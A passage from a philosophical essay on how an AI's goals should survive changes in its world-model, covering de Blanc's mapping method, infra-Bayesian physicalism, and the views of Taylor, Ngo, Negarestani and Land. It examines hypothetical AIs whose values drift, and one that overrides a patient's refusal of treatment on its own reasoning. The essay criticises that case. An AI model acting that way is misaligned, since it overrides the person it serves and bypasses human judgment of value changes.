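A critic who commented on the article disagreed, arguing that an agent can relearn what a programmer is under new physics by the same method it used to learn this the first time. The critic also thought that diamond was a misleading example, because it is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition by hand, which nobody would try to do for human values. The critic seems right about handwritten definitions. But an agent that relearns a concept may learn a slightly different one, and its designers would need a standard for judging whether the new concept matches the old.

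### De Blanc's map between two models

De Blanc proposes such a standard for simple models. Each model has a finite number of hidden states, which the agent doesn't observe directly. At each step, the agent takes an action, and the model moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives a sensor reading that depends on the new state. De Blanc assumes that the available actions and possible readings stay the same when the model changes, because they depend on the agent's body. The old and new models therefore have something in common even if their hidden states are nothing alike.

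De Blanc looks for a map φ from the new model, O₁, to the old one, O₀. For each new state, φ gives a probability distribution over old states. If U is the old utility function, the new one is U∘φ, so the value of a new state is the average value of the old states, weighted by the probabilities φ gives them.

This has the same form as V(m(w)), which describes how a person's values apply to the world through an everyday model. People got m from perception before there was any physics, but de Blanc's agent has to construct φ after it has changed its model of the world.

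He requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match them exactly, and if they have nearly the same structure, it should match them nearly exactly. He expects a near match because both models describe the same reality and so should resemble each other. That is plausible for two maps of one corridor, but much less plausible when one model describes a kitchen in terms of people and the other describes it in terms of particles. Those two models may not resemble each other in any way that this method could detect.

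To measure how good a match is, de Blanc introduces a second map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse. The agent can then predict the result of an action directly in the new model, or it can translate its situation into the old model with φ, predict the result there, and translate that back with φ⁻¹. In a good match the two predictions agree. The same should hold for predictions that start from the old model, and for predictions of what the sensors will read.

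The gap between two predictions is their Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P gives the true probabilities of the possible results and Q gives approximate ones, then

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) log [P(i) / Q(i)]

where the sum runs over the results i. The divergence is zero when Q equals P. When P is certain of one result, it is simply −log of the probability that Q gives to that result. With natural logarithms, that comes to about 0.69 if Q gives it a probability of one half, and it is infinite if Q rules the result out.

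For each action x, let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ be tables of the probabilities of moving between states in the old and new models, and let A₀ and A₁ be tables of the probabilities of each sensor reading in each state. De Blanc chooses φ and φ⁻¹ together to make this total as small as possible:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The first two terms compare predictions about movement, and the last two compare predictions about readings. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in each of the last two terms, which doesn't fit the paper's own explanation of them.)

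### The corridor with an extra square

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, but stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which has a value of 1, while every other square has a value of 0. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares.

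The table gives the best φ he found and the values it produces for two goals, his own and one he doesn't discuss, which is to stand on the second square from the left.

| New square | Old squares that φ matches it with | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
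| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over cleanly, and the agent walks to the new right end. This is partly because of the sensor terms, since only one old square and one new square produce the reading "right end". If φ matched new square 5 entirely with any other old square, it would assign zero probability to a reading that the agent is certain to get there, and the divergence would be infinite.

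The middle square has no such signature. If the agent moves right from there, in the new model it certainly arrives at square 4. On the detour through the old model, φ places it on old square 2 or 3 with about equal probability, the move takes it to old square 3 or the old right end, and φ⁻¹ translates the result back. The detour gives square 4 a probability of 0.36 and the right end about 0.50, so this prediction adds about 1.02 to the total. The search could not remove errors like this, because the old model's four squares don't behave like the new model's five.

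This matters when the goal is to stand on the second square. In the old corridor, that square was both next to the left end and two steps from the right end. In the new corridor, square 2 is next to the left end, but the middle square is two steps from the right end. The map gives full value to square 2 and about half (0.503) to the middle. If the designers cared about being next to the left end, the agent would still go to the correct square if it could. But it would rather stay in the middle than attempt a move with a 40 per cent chance of reaching square 2 and no value otherwise. If the designers cared about being two steps from the right end, the agent would head for the wrong square. Nothing in the corridor's structure shows which they meant.

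Ana's consent could raise the same problem. In ordinary cases, she both says yes and understands what she is agreeing to. A finer model of her brain might contain many states in which she does one without the other. A map like φ would divide the value of consent among these states according to how they behave, regardless of why consent mattered.

De Blanc notes that translating into the other ontology and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true of the ends and fairly true of the old model's inner squares, which return to themselves with a probability of about 0.85. But the new middle square returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, so the lost information is mostly about what the agent has just discovered.

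The program started from random values for φ and φ⁻¹ and made small improvements until it could find no more. A search like this can get stuck at a local optimum, a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The program found several, and the values above come from the best of ten runs. A run that stopped elsewhere could have given the agent a different goal, and ten runs do not prove that no better map exists. This hardly matters for a toy corridor, but it would matter if a patient's treatment depended on the random starting point.

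De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, limited to one class of models and too computationally demanding for large ones. He leaves open what to do if the agent gets new sensors, or if the two models divide time differently or are continuous. He imagines that programmers would specify a goal in one ontology they understood, and that before anyone switched the agent on, a procedure would translate the goal into every other ontology the agent might adopt. People could then inspect the results first, but only for ontologies that somebody had already thought of.

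### Goals over the agent's own inputs

An agent whose goal concerns only its sensory inputs, like the temperature agent that aimed at a thermometer reading, doesn't need a map. AIXI is such an agent, since it tries to maximise the numbers that arrive on its reward channel. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) allows a wider range of goals by dropping the reward channel and defining utility over whole histories of actions and observations. A best policy is then guaranteed to exist only if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that the distant future can't make a large difference to utility. Otherwise the agent may have a goal for which it is always better to take a certain action one step later, so no plan is best.

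A richer goal of this kind still covers only what reaches the sensors. Two worlds that produce the same history receive the same utility, so an illness of Ana's that never showed up in any reading would not affect it. De Blanc rejects such goals because the agent may still learn to manipulate its inputs, as with the match and the thermometer. De Blanc's corridor agent also relies on its sensors, but only to match one model to the other, and its goal is still about its location.

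### Goals over computations

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) considered and decided against a map like de Blanc's, which would attach to every physical theory a function from its states to an "axiological" ontology, the one in which the agent's values are stated. They object that such a map would distort Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. Suppose Ana's AI considers the hypothesis that the fine-structure constant, a basic constant of physics, doubles whenever Ana falls asleep. In terms of particles this is extremely complicated, because the hypothesis would have to specify Ana and her sleep atom by atom. But if every hypothesis already comes with a map from particles to Ana, mentioning her sleep adds almost no complexity, and the AI has to take the idea seriously. Kosoy and Appel also worry that an intelligence in another universe could exploit the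 map by writing a description of Ana's life directly into that universe's particles. The map would then be very short there, which would lead the AI to favour that universe over the real one.

They avoid the map by defining value over computations. A computation here is the running of a program, which can happen on silicon, neurons or anything else with the right organisation. The agent has connected beliefs about the physical world and the outputs of programs. For example, someone who types 7 × 9 into a working calculator expects the screen to show whatever 7 × 9 is. The agent's loss function, a utility function with the sign flipped so that lower is better, depends on the programs' outputs and on which facts about computations the physical world makes manifest. It isn't defined in terms of particles, fields or anything else that a new physical theory might replace.

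This requires a test for whether a physical world is running a given program. Kosoy described the test in terms of counterfactuals in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP (Filan, 2022). Suppose a program can output only 0 or 1, and the agent doesn't know which. The agent considers how the physical world would look if the output were 0 and how it would look if the output were 1. If the two worlds would look the same, the agent has no reason to think the program is running, but if they would look completely different, the program is certainly running.

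Whether a program is running can be a matter of probability. Suppose an agent predicts that a light would be red with probability 0.9 if the program's output were 1, and with probability 0.2 if it were 0. These predictions differ by 0.7, so by a result in Kosoy and Appel's paper, the probability that the program is not running is at most 0.3. The agent must start out unsure of the output, because otherwise it would have no alternative to compare. In this framework, the universe always counts as running 2 + 2.

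The "infra-Bayesian" in the theory's name refers to how it handles uncertainty. An ordinary Bayesian agent has one probability distribution over the possibilities, while an infra-Bayesian agent may have a set of them, with no view about which is likelier. The set can express a kind of ignorance that a single distribution can't. The agent judges each plan by the distribution in the set under which that plan does worst.

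To make such an agent care about diamond, designers choose a theory of physics in which diamond has a clear meaning. The agent then wants the universe to run computations that simulate this physics with a lot of diamond in it. Kosoy and Appel say there is no single right choice of definition. Designers could use a chemical or a molecular one, and the two may agree in our universe but differ in others. Kosoy and Appel have not worked out what to do if the chosen physics involves chance. They suggest that human preferences are much the same, except that the theory is a "theory of people" implicit in the brain.

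For Ana's AI, this solves the problem of unknown substrate, because the goal refers to the same computations however often physicists revise their account of what Ana is made of. It doesn't supply the theory of people, so somebody still has to say which computations amount to her being well. The framework also lets designers say clearly what it means for two physicalist agents to have the same goal, even if their bodies and senses differ. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), this is because all such agents have loss functions over the same kind of facts.

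Anyone who adopts the framework also accepts a disputed view in the philosophy of mind, since the agent can't value a thing more than a simulation of it. Filan asked Kosoy whether an agent could want chairs if the universe is classical but sofas if it is quantum. She replied that in a sense it could not, because it cares only about which computations run, not what runs them. The framework is designed so that discovering a new substrate never gives the agent a reason to care about something else. The number of copies doesn't matter either. Kosoy points out that a computer might calculate every byte twice to guard against errors, and it is unclear whether that makes two copies or one. Two copies of Ana's mind with exactly the same experiences would therefore count once, but a contented copy and a copy in pain would be different computations.

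### What the monotonicity principle rules out

The contented copy and the copy in pain raise the most serious problem for the original theory. Kosoy and Appel found that their agents have to obey what they call the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations can never increase the loss. Such an agent can welcome an extra computation or be indifferent to it, but it can't object to one, even if that computation is a copy in pain.

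The principle follows from how the agent treats its own ignorance. Any description of the world might be a coarse summary of a finer one that reveals more programs. Kosoy gave Filan the example that something beneath the quantum fields might encode large numbers of suffering humans. So the agent can be sure that a program is running but never sure that it isn't. Because the agent judges plans by the worst case, in which the program runs whatever the agent does, a wish that some program should not run has no effect on its choices.

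Designers could still write a loss function that penalises pain. Kosoy and Appel prove that the agent would then behave as if it had a different loss function, which gives each situation the highest loss of any situation in which all the same computations run, and possibly others. Suppose only two computations matter, Ana content and Ana in pain, and the designers choose the losses in the middle column.

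| Computations that run | Loss the designers intended | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 10 |
| Only Ana in pain | 10 | 10 |
| Only Ana content | 0 | 5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

The agent still prefers Ana content to Ana in pain, so it would treat her if it could. But it no longer sees any gain in stopping the pain if nothing takes its place. It is also indifferent to creating a copy of Ana in pain as long as a contented one exists somewhere. In a comment on the post, Kosoy accepted the general consequences that destroying the universe is always the worst possible outcome and that adding a separate world, however terrible, can never make things worse.

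Few people who care about suffering would accept this principle, and Kosoy and Appel call the situation odd. They think the most plausible explanation is that humans are not perfect physicalists. They also consider that the formalism may be wrong, that an agent can never be sure death is the end, and that people should accept the principle, which they find the least plausible option. Kosoy names the principle as the theory's main caveat in a review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*.

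Kosoy and Appel argue that the damage might be small in practice. An AI that had learned its user's loss function would go wrong if it had to choose between the destruction of everything and something worse, but they say things would already have gone badly wrong by then. It might also go wrong by creating several separate worlds, some of them bad, though they see little incentive for it to do so. This seems too optimistic. To predict how Ana would respond to a painful treatment, an AI might run a detailed simulation of her, with simulated pain as a by-product. Under the monotonicity principle, the AI could not count that pain as a reason against running the simulation.

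*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the restriction. When the agent works out which programs are running, it now considers only possibilities in which as few are running as its beliefs about physics allow, and discards those in which extra programs might be running unseen. It can then be confident that a program isn't running, so it can prefer that the program not run and act on the goal in the middle column of the table.

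The 2021 paper mentioned a fix of this kind and warned that it would probably interfere with learning. A footnote to the 2025 post illustrates part of the problem. In its example, an agent that knows nothing about how a program relates to the physical world confidently concludes that the two are unconnected, instead of leaving thePossibility open. When it learns more, it may have to accept a possibility it had earlier ruled out, which could never happen under the original rule. The post calls the lack of a learning theory the framework's biggest remaining gap. An AI that reasoned this way about an unfamiliar kind of mind could take its own ignorance as proof that the mind was not in pain.

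## The case for letting values change with the ontology

Anchoring and translation both aim to keep the AI that looks after Ana wanting what it wanted at the start, no matter what it learns. Some writers forecast that a mind's values will change as its picture of the world improves, whatever its designers intend. Others recommend that the values change, because the old ones partly rested on a poor picture. A person can accept the forecast and dread it, or accept the recommendation and doubt that any machine will follow it. This section starts with the forecast because its arguments are more precise.

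### Orthogonal, diagonal, oblique

Most of the forecasters dispute the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised. This is the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, which is a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a machine far more intelligent than any human could have making paperclips as its only final goal. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes this weak form, which concerns only what is possible, from a strong form. In the strong form, an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder to create than the goal is to compute, so intelligence doesn't favour some goals over others.

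The opposite extreme is the idea that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence grows. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the diagonality thesis and rejects both extremes. In 2024 Taylor proposed the obliqueness thesis, that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without bringing all agents to the same ones. Taylor argues that minds don't divide neatly into values that thinking leaves unchanged and beliefs that it moves towards the truth.

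One of Taylor's arguments for letting values change with the ontology is that we can't tell from an agent's choices which beliefs and which values produced them. Suppose Ana has a cough, which may be bacterial or viral. Her AI gives each a probability of 0.5. It values antibiotics at 6 if the cough is bacterial and −4 if it is viral, and values waiting at 0 either way. Antibiotics are worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1, so it recommends them. A second AI thinks a bacterial cough is twice as likely as a viral one, but cares half as much about everything that happens if the cough is bacterial. To it, antibiotics are worth ⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × (−4) = ⅔. Every option scores two thirds of what it scores for the first AI, so the two always make the same recommendation.

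Suppose the second AI now decides that it had no grounds for its extra confidence in bacteria. It lowers that probability to 0.5 and keeps its values. Antibiotics are then worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−4) = −0.5, so it waits. "Improve the beliefs and leave the values alone" is therefore an ambiguous instruction, because the result depends on how beliefs are divided from values, which behaviour can't settle. Taylor rightly regards this as one of the weaker arguments. It doesn't show that values must change, since an AI whose designers had recorded the division could respect it.

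Another argument uses logical induction, the theory of limited reasoners on which Demski also relied. Some mathematical statements can be neither proved nor disproved, so proof never settles what probability a reasoner should give them, but a logical inductor keeps adjusting those probabilities to fit its other beliefs. Taylor suggests adding a symbol for utility to the reasoner's language. Its judgments about which outcomes have high utility would then shift as it thought for longer, but nothing would guarantee that two such reasoners would reach the same judgments. This is a good model of an oblique agent, but whether it fits Ana's AI depends on whether the designers let the AI work out its utilities by reasoning or fixed them separately.

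### Does a better ontology bend the goal?

The argument that bears most directly on the two images is Taylor's. Taylor argues that more intelligent agents adopt more realistic ontologies, and that utility functions are naturally stated in terms of some ontology, so intelligence and utility functions are correlated. Taylor adds that nobody knows a satisfactory way to rescue the old utility function once the ontology has changed. Taylor concludes that strong orthogonality is false, and that weak orthogonality may be false too if some values don't fit a realistic ontology. On this view, caring about paperclips is natural at roughly human intelligence and increasingly odd above it, and the same could be true of caring about Ana.

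The first two steps are plausible. The third is more questionable than it looks, because intelligence correlates with the vocabulary an agent uses to state its goal, and two agents can state a goal differently but rank every outcome the same way. Whether a new vocabulary brings new preferences depends entirely on the rescue, so the argument rests on its last step.

Taylor's reason for pessimism is that rescues involve distortion. In the ideal case, the new ontology would agree with the old one and merely add detail. Mathematicians call the map between two such structures a homomorphism. If φ translates new states into old ones, and x is any action, then

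φ(result of x in the new model) = result of x in the old model, starting from φ(state)

This is an exact form of the agreement de Blanc's method looks for. His corridor agent did not reach exact agreement at the middle square, and Taylor thinks real changes in physics don't allow it either. Someone who believes a house has certain rooms, and then finds it has more rooms connected in other ways, can line up the two floor plans only by distorting one of them. A theorist could define a measure of distortion and minimise it, as de Blanc did. But Taylor asks why anyone should trust that measure over another, and suspects that choosing one is more a matter of preference than of rationality.

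This is a fair criticism of de Blanc's method. It doesn't follow that every value gets bent along with the terms that express it. Suppose Ana wants her two sons to hear about her illness at the same moment, so that neither learns it from the other. In Newton's physics, two phone calls either are simultaneous or are not. In Einstein's, observers who move relative to each other disagree about it, by roughly

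vd / c²

where v is the observers' relative speed, d is the distance between the calls and c is the speed of light. If the sons live 4,000 kilometres apart and one observer is in an airliner flying at 250 metres per second, the disagreement comes to about eleven billionths of a second. Nobody's values are in trouble. If the sons lived four light years apart and the observer passed at a tenth of the speed of light, it would be nearly five months, and "at the same moment" would no longer pick out anything definite.

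Yet what Ana wanted is still definite. She wanted neither son to be able to receive a message from the other before his own call arrived, and under relativity all observers agree on whether that condition is met. Her reason for using the old term therefore has an exact counterpart in the new physics, even though the term itself does not. De Blanc's procedure could not have found this counterpart, because it compares only how the two models behave and has no information about anyone's reasons.

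The distortion is real, but its size depends on how far from familiar conditions the goal is applied, and a translator who knows the goal's purpose can sometimes avoid it. Knowing the purpose helps less with welfare, where people disagree about what the purpose is. Because distance matters, the forecast is somewhat plausible for very capable systems, since they are the ones that might act at the equivalent of four light years.

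Taylor also relies heavily on the lack of a solution so far. Wei Dai, who had hoped for a general algorithm to move an agent from any ontology to any other, replied that unsatisfying early attempts are very weak evidence that no such algorithm exists. That seems right, since few people have worked on the problem.

### Goals that are cheap to state

An ontology could also affect values without anyone trying to translate them. Taylor points out that a goal is shorter to describe if it reuses concepts the mind already has. Richard Ngo has likewise discussed how pressure to compress could favour goals that are simple in the new ontology's terms.

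A common way to model a preference for simplicity gives a description of L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. Two goals, "Ana is well" and "Ana's stress hormones are low", might fit an AI's training about equally well. In a language with a word for persons, the first might take 30 bits and the second 50, which favours the goal about Ana's welfare by 2²⁰, or about a million to one. In a language of molecules, the first might need 5,000 bits to state what a person is and what it takes for one to be well, while the second needs only 900. The hormone goal is then favoured by 2⁴¹⁰⁰ to one. These numbers are invented, but the reversal doesn't depend on their exact size.

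The argument has two gaps. First, it applies to a process that is still choosing among goals, such as training. An agent that already has a goal has no obvious reason to swap it for one with a shorter description. Second, the reuse of concepts can also favour the everyday goal. If an AI has to predict what people will say and do, it may keep a concept of a person for that purpose, and a goal that refers to this concept then takes only a few more bits to specify. The argument therefore applies only to a goal whose terms the AI no longer uses for anything else.

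### What the forecast leaves standing

Weak orthogonality is compatible with most of this. One reader of Taylor's essay replied that an agent of any intelligence should still be able to acquire, by some path of learning, any coherent utility function over an ontology close to reality. Taylor's arguments are mainly about which minds are likely, rather than which are possible. A highly intelligent AI that cares about Ana is therefore still possible, but designers can't expect to get one by accident.

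Physics students learn that music is a pattern of pressure in the air and leave the course with the same taste in music, which is a counterexample to any simple version of the forecast. Taylor's account allows for this, because the parts of human motivation that resist reflection may belong to an older, evolved ontology, while the values people state and argue about do change, as they did for many readers of the philosopher Peter Singer's work on animals. But those readers changed their minds because of an argument about suffering, not a new theory of matter. The human evidence suggests that people change their values much more in response to arguments about values than in response to physics.

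Gillis argues that people survive large changes of world view because nobody has a single, uniform utility function. Someone getting coffee in the morning weighs things differently from the same person walking home in the evening, and each of these partial selves works on the new idea in its own way. Some struggle and some cope, and when they merge again the whole person has changed a little. Gillis therefore expects values to drift in any mind able to do radical science, and thinks that an AI rigid enough to keep pursuing paperclips would be too rigid to make the discoveries that would make it dangerous.

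That inference depends on this being the only way through an ontological crisis. Gillis states this condition but doesn't show that it holds. The partial selves explain how a brain that stores facts and values in the same tissue can cope with such a crisis. A system that kept its goal and its scientific knowledge in separate components might not need partial selves, but it would face the translation problem instead.

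Taylor's obliqueness thesis doesn't imply that superintelligent machines would be morally good or that people should give up trying to influence them. Taylor compares the situation to steering a boat in a current, where the crew has to both use the rudder and allow for the current to reach its destination.

### From forecast to progress

Richard Ngo's essay *Science-informed normativity* (2022) goes further and treats some of these changes as improvements. Ngo would rather ask how far people's values converge or diverge as their ontologies improve, if they restate the old values in the new terms in some reasonable way. He prefers this to the usual philosophical question of whether there are objective moral facts. Moral realism gains support if values that start far apart end up close together, and loses support if values that start close together end up far apart.

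Ngo gives one example in which a new ontology makes two people's values more alike, and another in which it makes them less alike. In the first, one person cares only about their own pleasure and the other cares about everyone's. Both come to accept the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that being the same person over time is a matter of degree. The altruist hardly has to change, but a reasonable egoist starts to give some weight to people who are partly the same person as them, and so moves towards the altruist. In the second example, two people are strongly opposed to coercion, and both come to think of themselves as made up of subagents that want different things, such as a career, friends and a clear conscience. One decides that coercion still means coercing others. The other decides that it is also wrong for conscience to bully the rest of the mind with guilt, and begins to make fewer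 moral sacrifices.

The argument depends on which reformulations of values count as reasonable. Ngo observes that without some limit there will always be wild ones, such as pretending to have the old ontology and acting on the old values. That sounds uncomfortably like anchoring, except that an anchored AI needn't pretend anything. It can hold that Ana consists of particles and is also a person, just as a ladder consists of pieces of wood and is also a ladder. Ngo's clearer example of irrationality is someone who no longer thinks "soul" is a meaningful concept but still values people's souls. Whether "person" turns out to be like "ladder" or like "soul" depends on facts about persons, and can't be settled just by the AI having a new ontology.

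The standard of reasonableness may itself change. People state it in terms of beliefs, preferences and decisions, and psychology has already complicated those notions by separating conscious from unconscious processes. Ngo suggests that if different standards converge as ontologies improve, "reasonable" can mean whatever they converge on. If they diverge, Ngo concludes that "anything goes".

Ngo is more hopeful about standards of rationality than about morality, partly because mathematics constrains what counts as rational. An agent with inconsistent preferences can be led through a series of bets that guarantees it a loss, which most agents would want to avoid. But these constraints govern how preferences fit together and leave most of their content open, so an agent that consistently wants Ana to suffer can still satisfy them.

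Ngo then defines moral progress as any reasonable restatement of values in a better ontology. By this definition, both opponents of coercion have made progress, although they now disagree about whether to suppress their own reluctance for the sake of others. Designers who wanted Ana's AI to make moral progress would learn from the definition that it should update its terms, but not which of two incompatible updates to hope for.

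### Negarestani: revising the human in the name of reason

The philosopher Reza Negarestani, who draws unusually heavily on Sellars, recommends the most ambitious revision. He calls his position rational inhumanism, a misleading name for a version of humanism taken to what he regards as its conclusion.

The argument starts from the claim in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I* (Negarestani, 2014) that what makes someone human, in the sense that matters, is the ability to give and ask for reasons, and to acknowledge a rule as binding rather than merely behave in line with it. Membership of a biological species is not what counts. A thermostat responds reliably to cold, but a person can also be wrong about the cold and be told so.

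Negarestani argues that committing to something means taking on whatever else it turns out to involve. If someone commits to looking after Ana and finds that this requires learning about her illness, they have to learn about it or stop claiming the commitment. When two commitments clash, one of them has to change. People committed to humanity must likewise work out what being human involves. Since being human is a matter of responding to reasons, they must be ready to revise their picture of the human whenever there are reasons against it. On this view, someone who declares that picture final is no longer committed to humanity.

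Finally, only reason is entitled to assess reason. *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II* (Negarestani, 2014) therefore describes a programme of revision "over which human has no hold". Any commitment that prevents revision ought to be updated or, if it can't be, discarded. If an AI's designers had permanently fixed its goal to today's concept of a person, that goal would seem to be a clear example of such a commitment.

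*The Inhuman (shortened version)*, a later summary by Negarestani (2022), proposes to revise "the manifest portrait of the human" rather than discard it, keeping certain norms constant. Beings who can judge, give reasons and take responsibility stay at the centre, but they are no longer assumed to need a particular body, origin or set of inclinations. An animal or a machine could therefore earn the title "human". Negarestani argues that traditional humanists and antihumanists, despite their apparent opposition, both make the mistake of deriving an "ought" from a description. Traditional humanists derive what people should do from a fixed human essence, while antihumanists derive it from the discovery that there is no such essence, or only a modest one.

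Negarestani builds on Sellars, who kept "we shall" and expected science to replace the descriptions of what we shall do and when. Negarestani also keeps "we shall", but lets both the membership of "we" and the shared intentions change. Moynihan's *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist* (2019), a sympathetic review of Negarestani's later work, gives much the same reason as Sellars for thinking that science can't displace this normative core. Saying that a child ought not to misuse a word doesn't report how often the child misuses it, and the remark would stand even if the child got it wrong every time. This is a reason to keep normative language in general, but not any particular norm, so the norm against deceiving Ana is as open to revision as the rest.

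Negarestani's *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018) treats the history of philosophy as a programme for artificial general intelligence. *Spirit in the Crypt* (Le 2019), a hostile but detailed review, describes the book's central thought experiment, in which an automaton starts with sensors and some preferences but no concepts. It learns to distinguish how things are from how they seem only when it joins a community of speakers who dispute its reports. If it says that something is red and another speaker convinces it that the thing is red mixed with blue, it has to accept that the thing is purple, along with whatever follows from that. Other speakers can challenge its goals in the same way, and it can revise them. The book concludes that machines with concepts and autonomy will have ideals that reason can correct, and Le takes this to mean that nobody need fear a malevolent machine.

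That conclusion is much too quick, because someone can be open to correction without ever being corrected. Many people who give and ask for reasons fluently have gone on doing terrible things, sometimes with long justifications. And even if a machine that no argument could sway doesn't count as truly intelligent on this definition, it could still be extremely good at achieving its goals. *Reza Negarestani's Intelligence & Spirit*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the book doesn't engage with arguments about alignment, and that omission weakens its case here.

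Negarestani is not fully confident in the earlier essay. The 2022 summary mentions "critical objections" to it but leaves them for another occasion. Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a deliberately polemical talk, returns to the essay to set it against the philosopher Nick Land.

### Land: intelligence as its own end

Land is the natural opponent, because Land also rejects human self-regard but keeps none of the norms. *Against Orthogonality*, a post by Land that *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes, attacks the idea that values are independent of intelligence. It starts from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's basic AI drives, the subgoals that almost any goal would give a machine, such as acquiring resources. Le, who sides with Land, sets out the rest of the argument. An agent needs intelligence to get whatever it wants, so wanting any end means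 wanting intelligence. Intelligence is therefore what every agent really wants, and the supposed final goal is only an occasion for pursuing it. An AI that understood this would devote all its effort to improving itself.

The premise is roughly true and the conclusion doesn't follow. Every car journey needs fuel, but that doesn't make a petrol station the real destination. A small example shows what goes wrong. An AI has ten days to help patients. It can help one patient a day, and each day that it spends on improving itself lets it help one more patient on every day that remains. If it spends k days on improvement, it helps

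(1 + k)(10 − k)

patients. Four days of improvement gives 5 × 6 = 30, and five gives 6 × 5 = 30. Ten days gives 11 × 0 = 0. An AI that wants intelligence for the sake of patients stops about halfway. An AI that wants intelligence for its own sake never stops, and helps nobody. These are different agents with different goals, which is all that orthogonality requires.

Land's better argument is about survival. Agents that fail to cultivate their intelligence are likely to lose out to agents that do, so the minds that survive may be those that behave as if intelligence were the ultimate goal. This forecast could be sound under fierce competition, but it gives no reason to approve of the result. Moynihan aptly contrasts Land, who sees intelligence as mere power, with Negarestani, who sees it as the power to be correct.

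Le counters that Negarestani has mistaken one local kind of intelligence, the kind that argues in a language, for the only kind. Land's example of another kind is bitcoin, whose network settles which payments are genuine without anyone debating it. The charge has some merit, since an AI might well be brilliant without being good at conversation. But bitcoin is an odd model for ethics, because the network can establish that a payment took place but not whether Ana should have been pressed to make it.

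### Bratton: alignment in both directions

In a talk apparently from 2023, published by the research programme Antikythera, the philosopher of technology Benjamin Bratton uses Sellars's term to complain that people ask AI to resemble the manifest image of human thought, meaning thought as people imagine they do it. Bratton argues that this distracts them from similarities between machines and brains that common sense never noticed. For example, research on how AI systems detect edges in images led scientists to look for a similar, previously unidentified mechanism in human brains. Like telescopes, such systems may change what people believe about themselves.

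Bratton calls alignment and AI ethics together necessary but insufficient. He proposes that alignment run both ways, with AI adjusting to what is wise in human culture and culture adjusting to what AI reveals. The second adjustment is sensible for matters of knowledge. If AI reveals that people misunderstand their own memories, courts should take that into account. It is less clear what an AI could reveal about how anyone should treat Ana. For example, learning that her brain works by constant prediction wouldn't settle whether her doctor may lie to her.

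In Bratton's picture, people revise their own values as culture adjusts to what AI has revealed, and the AI serves as a source of evidence. This is much safer than an AI that draws its own conclusions about values and acts on them.

### Who may revise, and what counts as correcting

Even if our conception of ourselves is revisable, an AI should revise it only if it has the standing to do so and the revision would be a correction, not just a change.

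Negarestani is impatient with the question of standing. *Part I* lists "who decides?" among the automatic responses of what it calls kitsch Marxism, a style of criticism that questions every norm and proposes none. The impatience is understandable, because the question can be used to avoid discussing what the better norm would be. But it isn't always an evasion. Glass Bead's *inhumanism reason blackness feminism* asks for ways of thinking about inhumanism that take violence into account, and people have long revised who counts as fully human without consulting those they left out.

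Negarestani's own theory also makes the question unavoidable. If norms exist only where members of a community can challenge one another, a change inside one machine that nobody can dispute isn't yet a revision of a shared norm. Suppose Ana's AI concludes that consent is a muddled concept and gives her a treatment she would have refused. Even if it is right about the concept, it has broken the rule without changing it, like Sellars's passenger who pushes onto the train first. If the AI has earned a place in the community, it has a voice there, but so does Ana, who is the one receiving the treatment.

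Negarestani might answer that this lets the slowest reasoners hold back the rest. According to the 2022 summary, people ought to recognise the freedom of anything that has earned the title of human to do what it thinks ought to be done. But freedom to run one's own life is different from authority over someone else's. If a fully rational machine had agreed to look after Ana on certain terms, it would still owe her notice before changing those terms.

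It is harder to distinguish correction from drift, though some cases are clear. An AI thinks Ana has stopped doing her exercises out of laziness. It then learns that she has an underactive thyroid, which causes exhaustion, and stops blaming her. Its existing standard that nobody should be blamed for what they can't help supports this change, given the new information. Another AI starts tracking Ana's stress hormones instead of her welfare because they are easier to represent. That explains the change, but nothing in the AI's original goal justifies it. A designer could therefore ask whether the AI's earlier standards, together with what it has since learned, support any proposed change.

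The test works less well on Ngo's opponents of coercion, since their opposition seems to support both revisions. It fails when the standards themselves change. One might then look back from the new position and ask whether the changes that led there make sense as a series of improvements. Moynihan reads Negarestani as relying on a history of this kind, in which each stage makes explicit what was only partly understood before. But an AI whose values had drifted could tell such a story too, because it would judge the changes by its new standards and so see them as improvements.

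So we can't justify a revision by hindsight alone, or a deep revision by the old standards. The remaining option is to make the change in steps small enough that the people concerned can judge each one before it takes effect. This is close to letting the AI extend its concepts by reflection under human standards.

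## The case for extending human concepts by human-style reflection

To extend its concepts by reflection, Ana's AI would compare a new case with familiar ones, look for a principle that covers them all, and settle on an answer that people would endorse if they thought it through. As with anchoring, the goal is still defined in terms of persons and welfare. But the boundaries of those terms can change, and human judgment, rather than the AI's new ontology, determines which changes are acceptable.

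### How people stretch a concept

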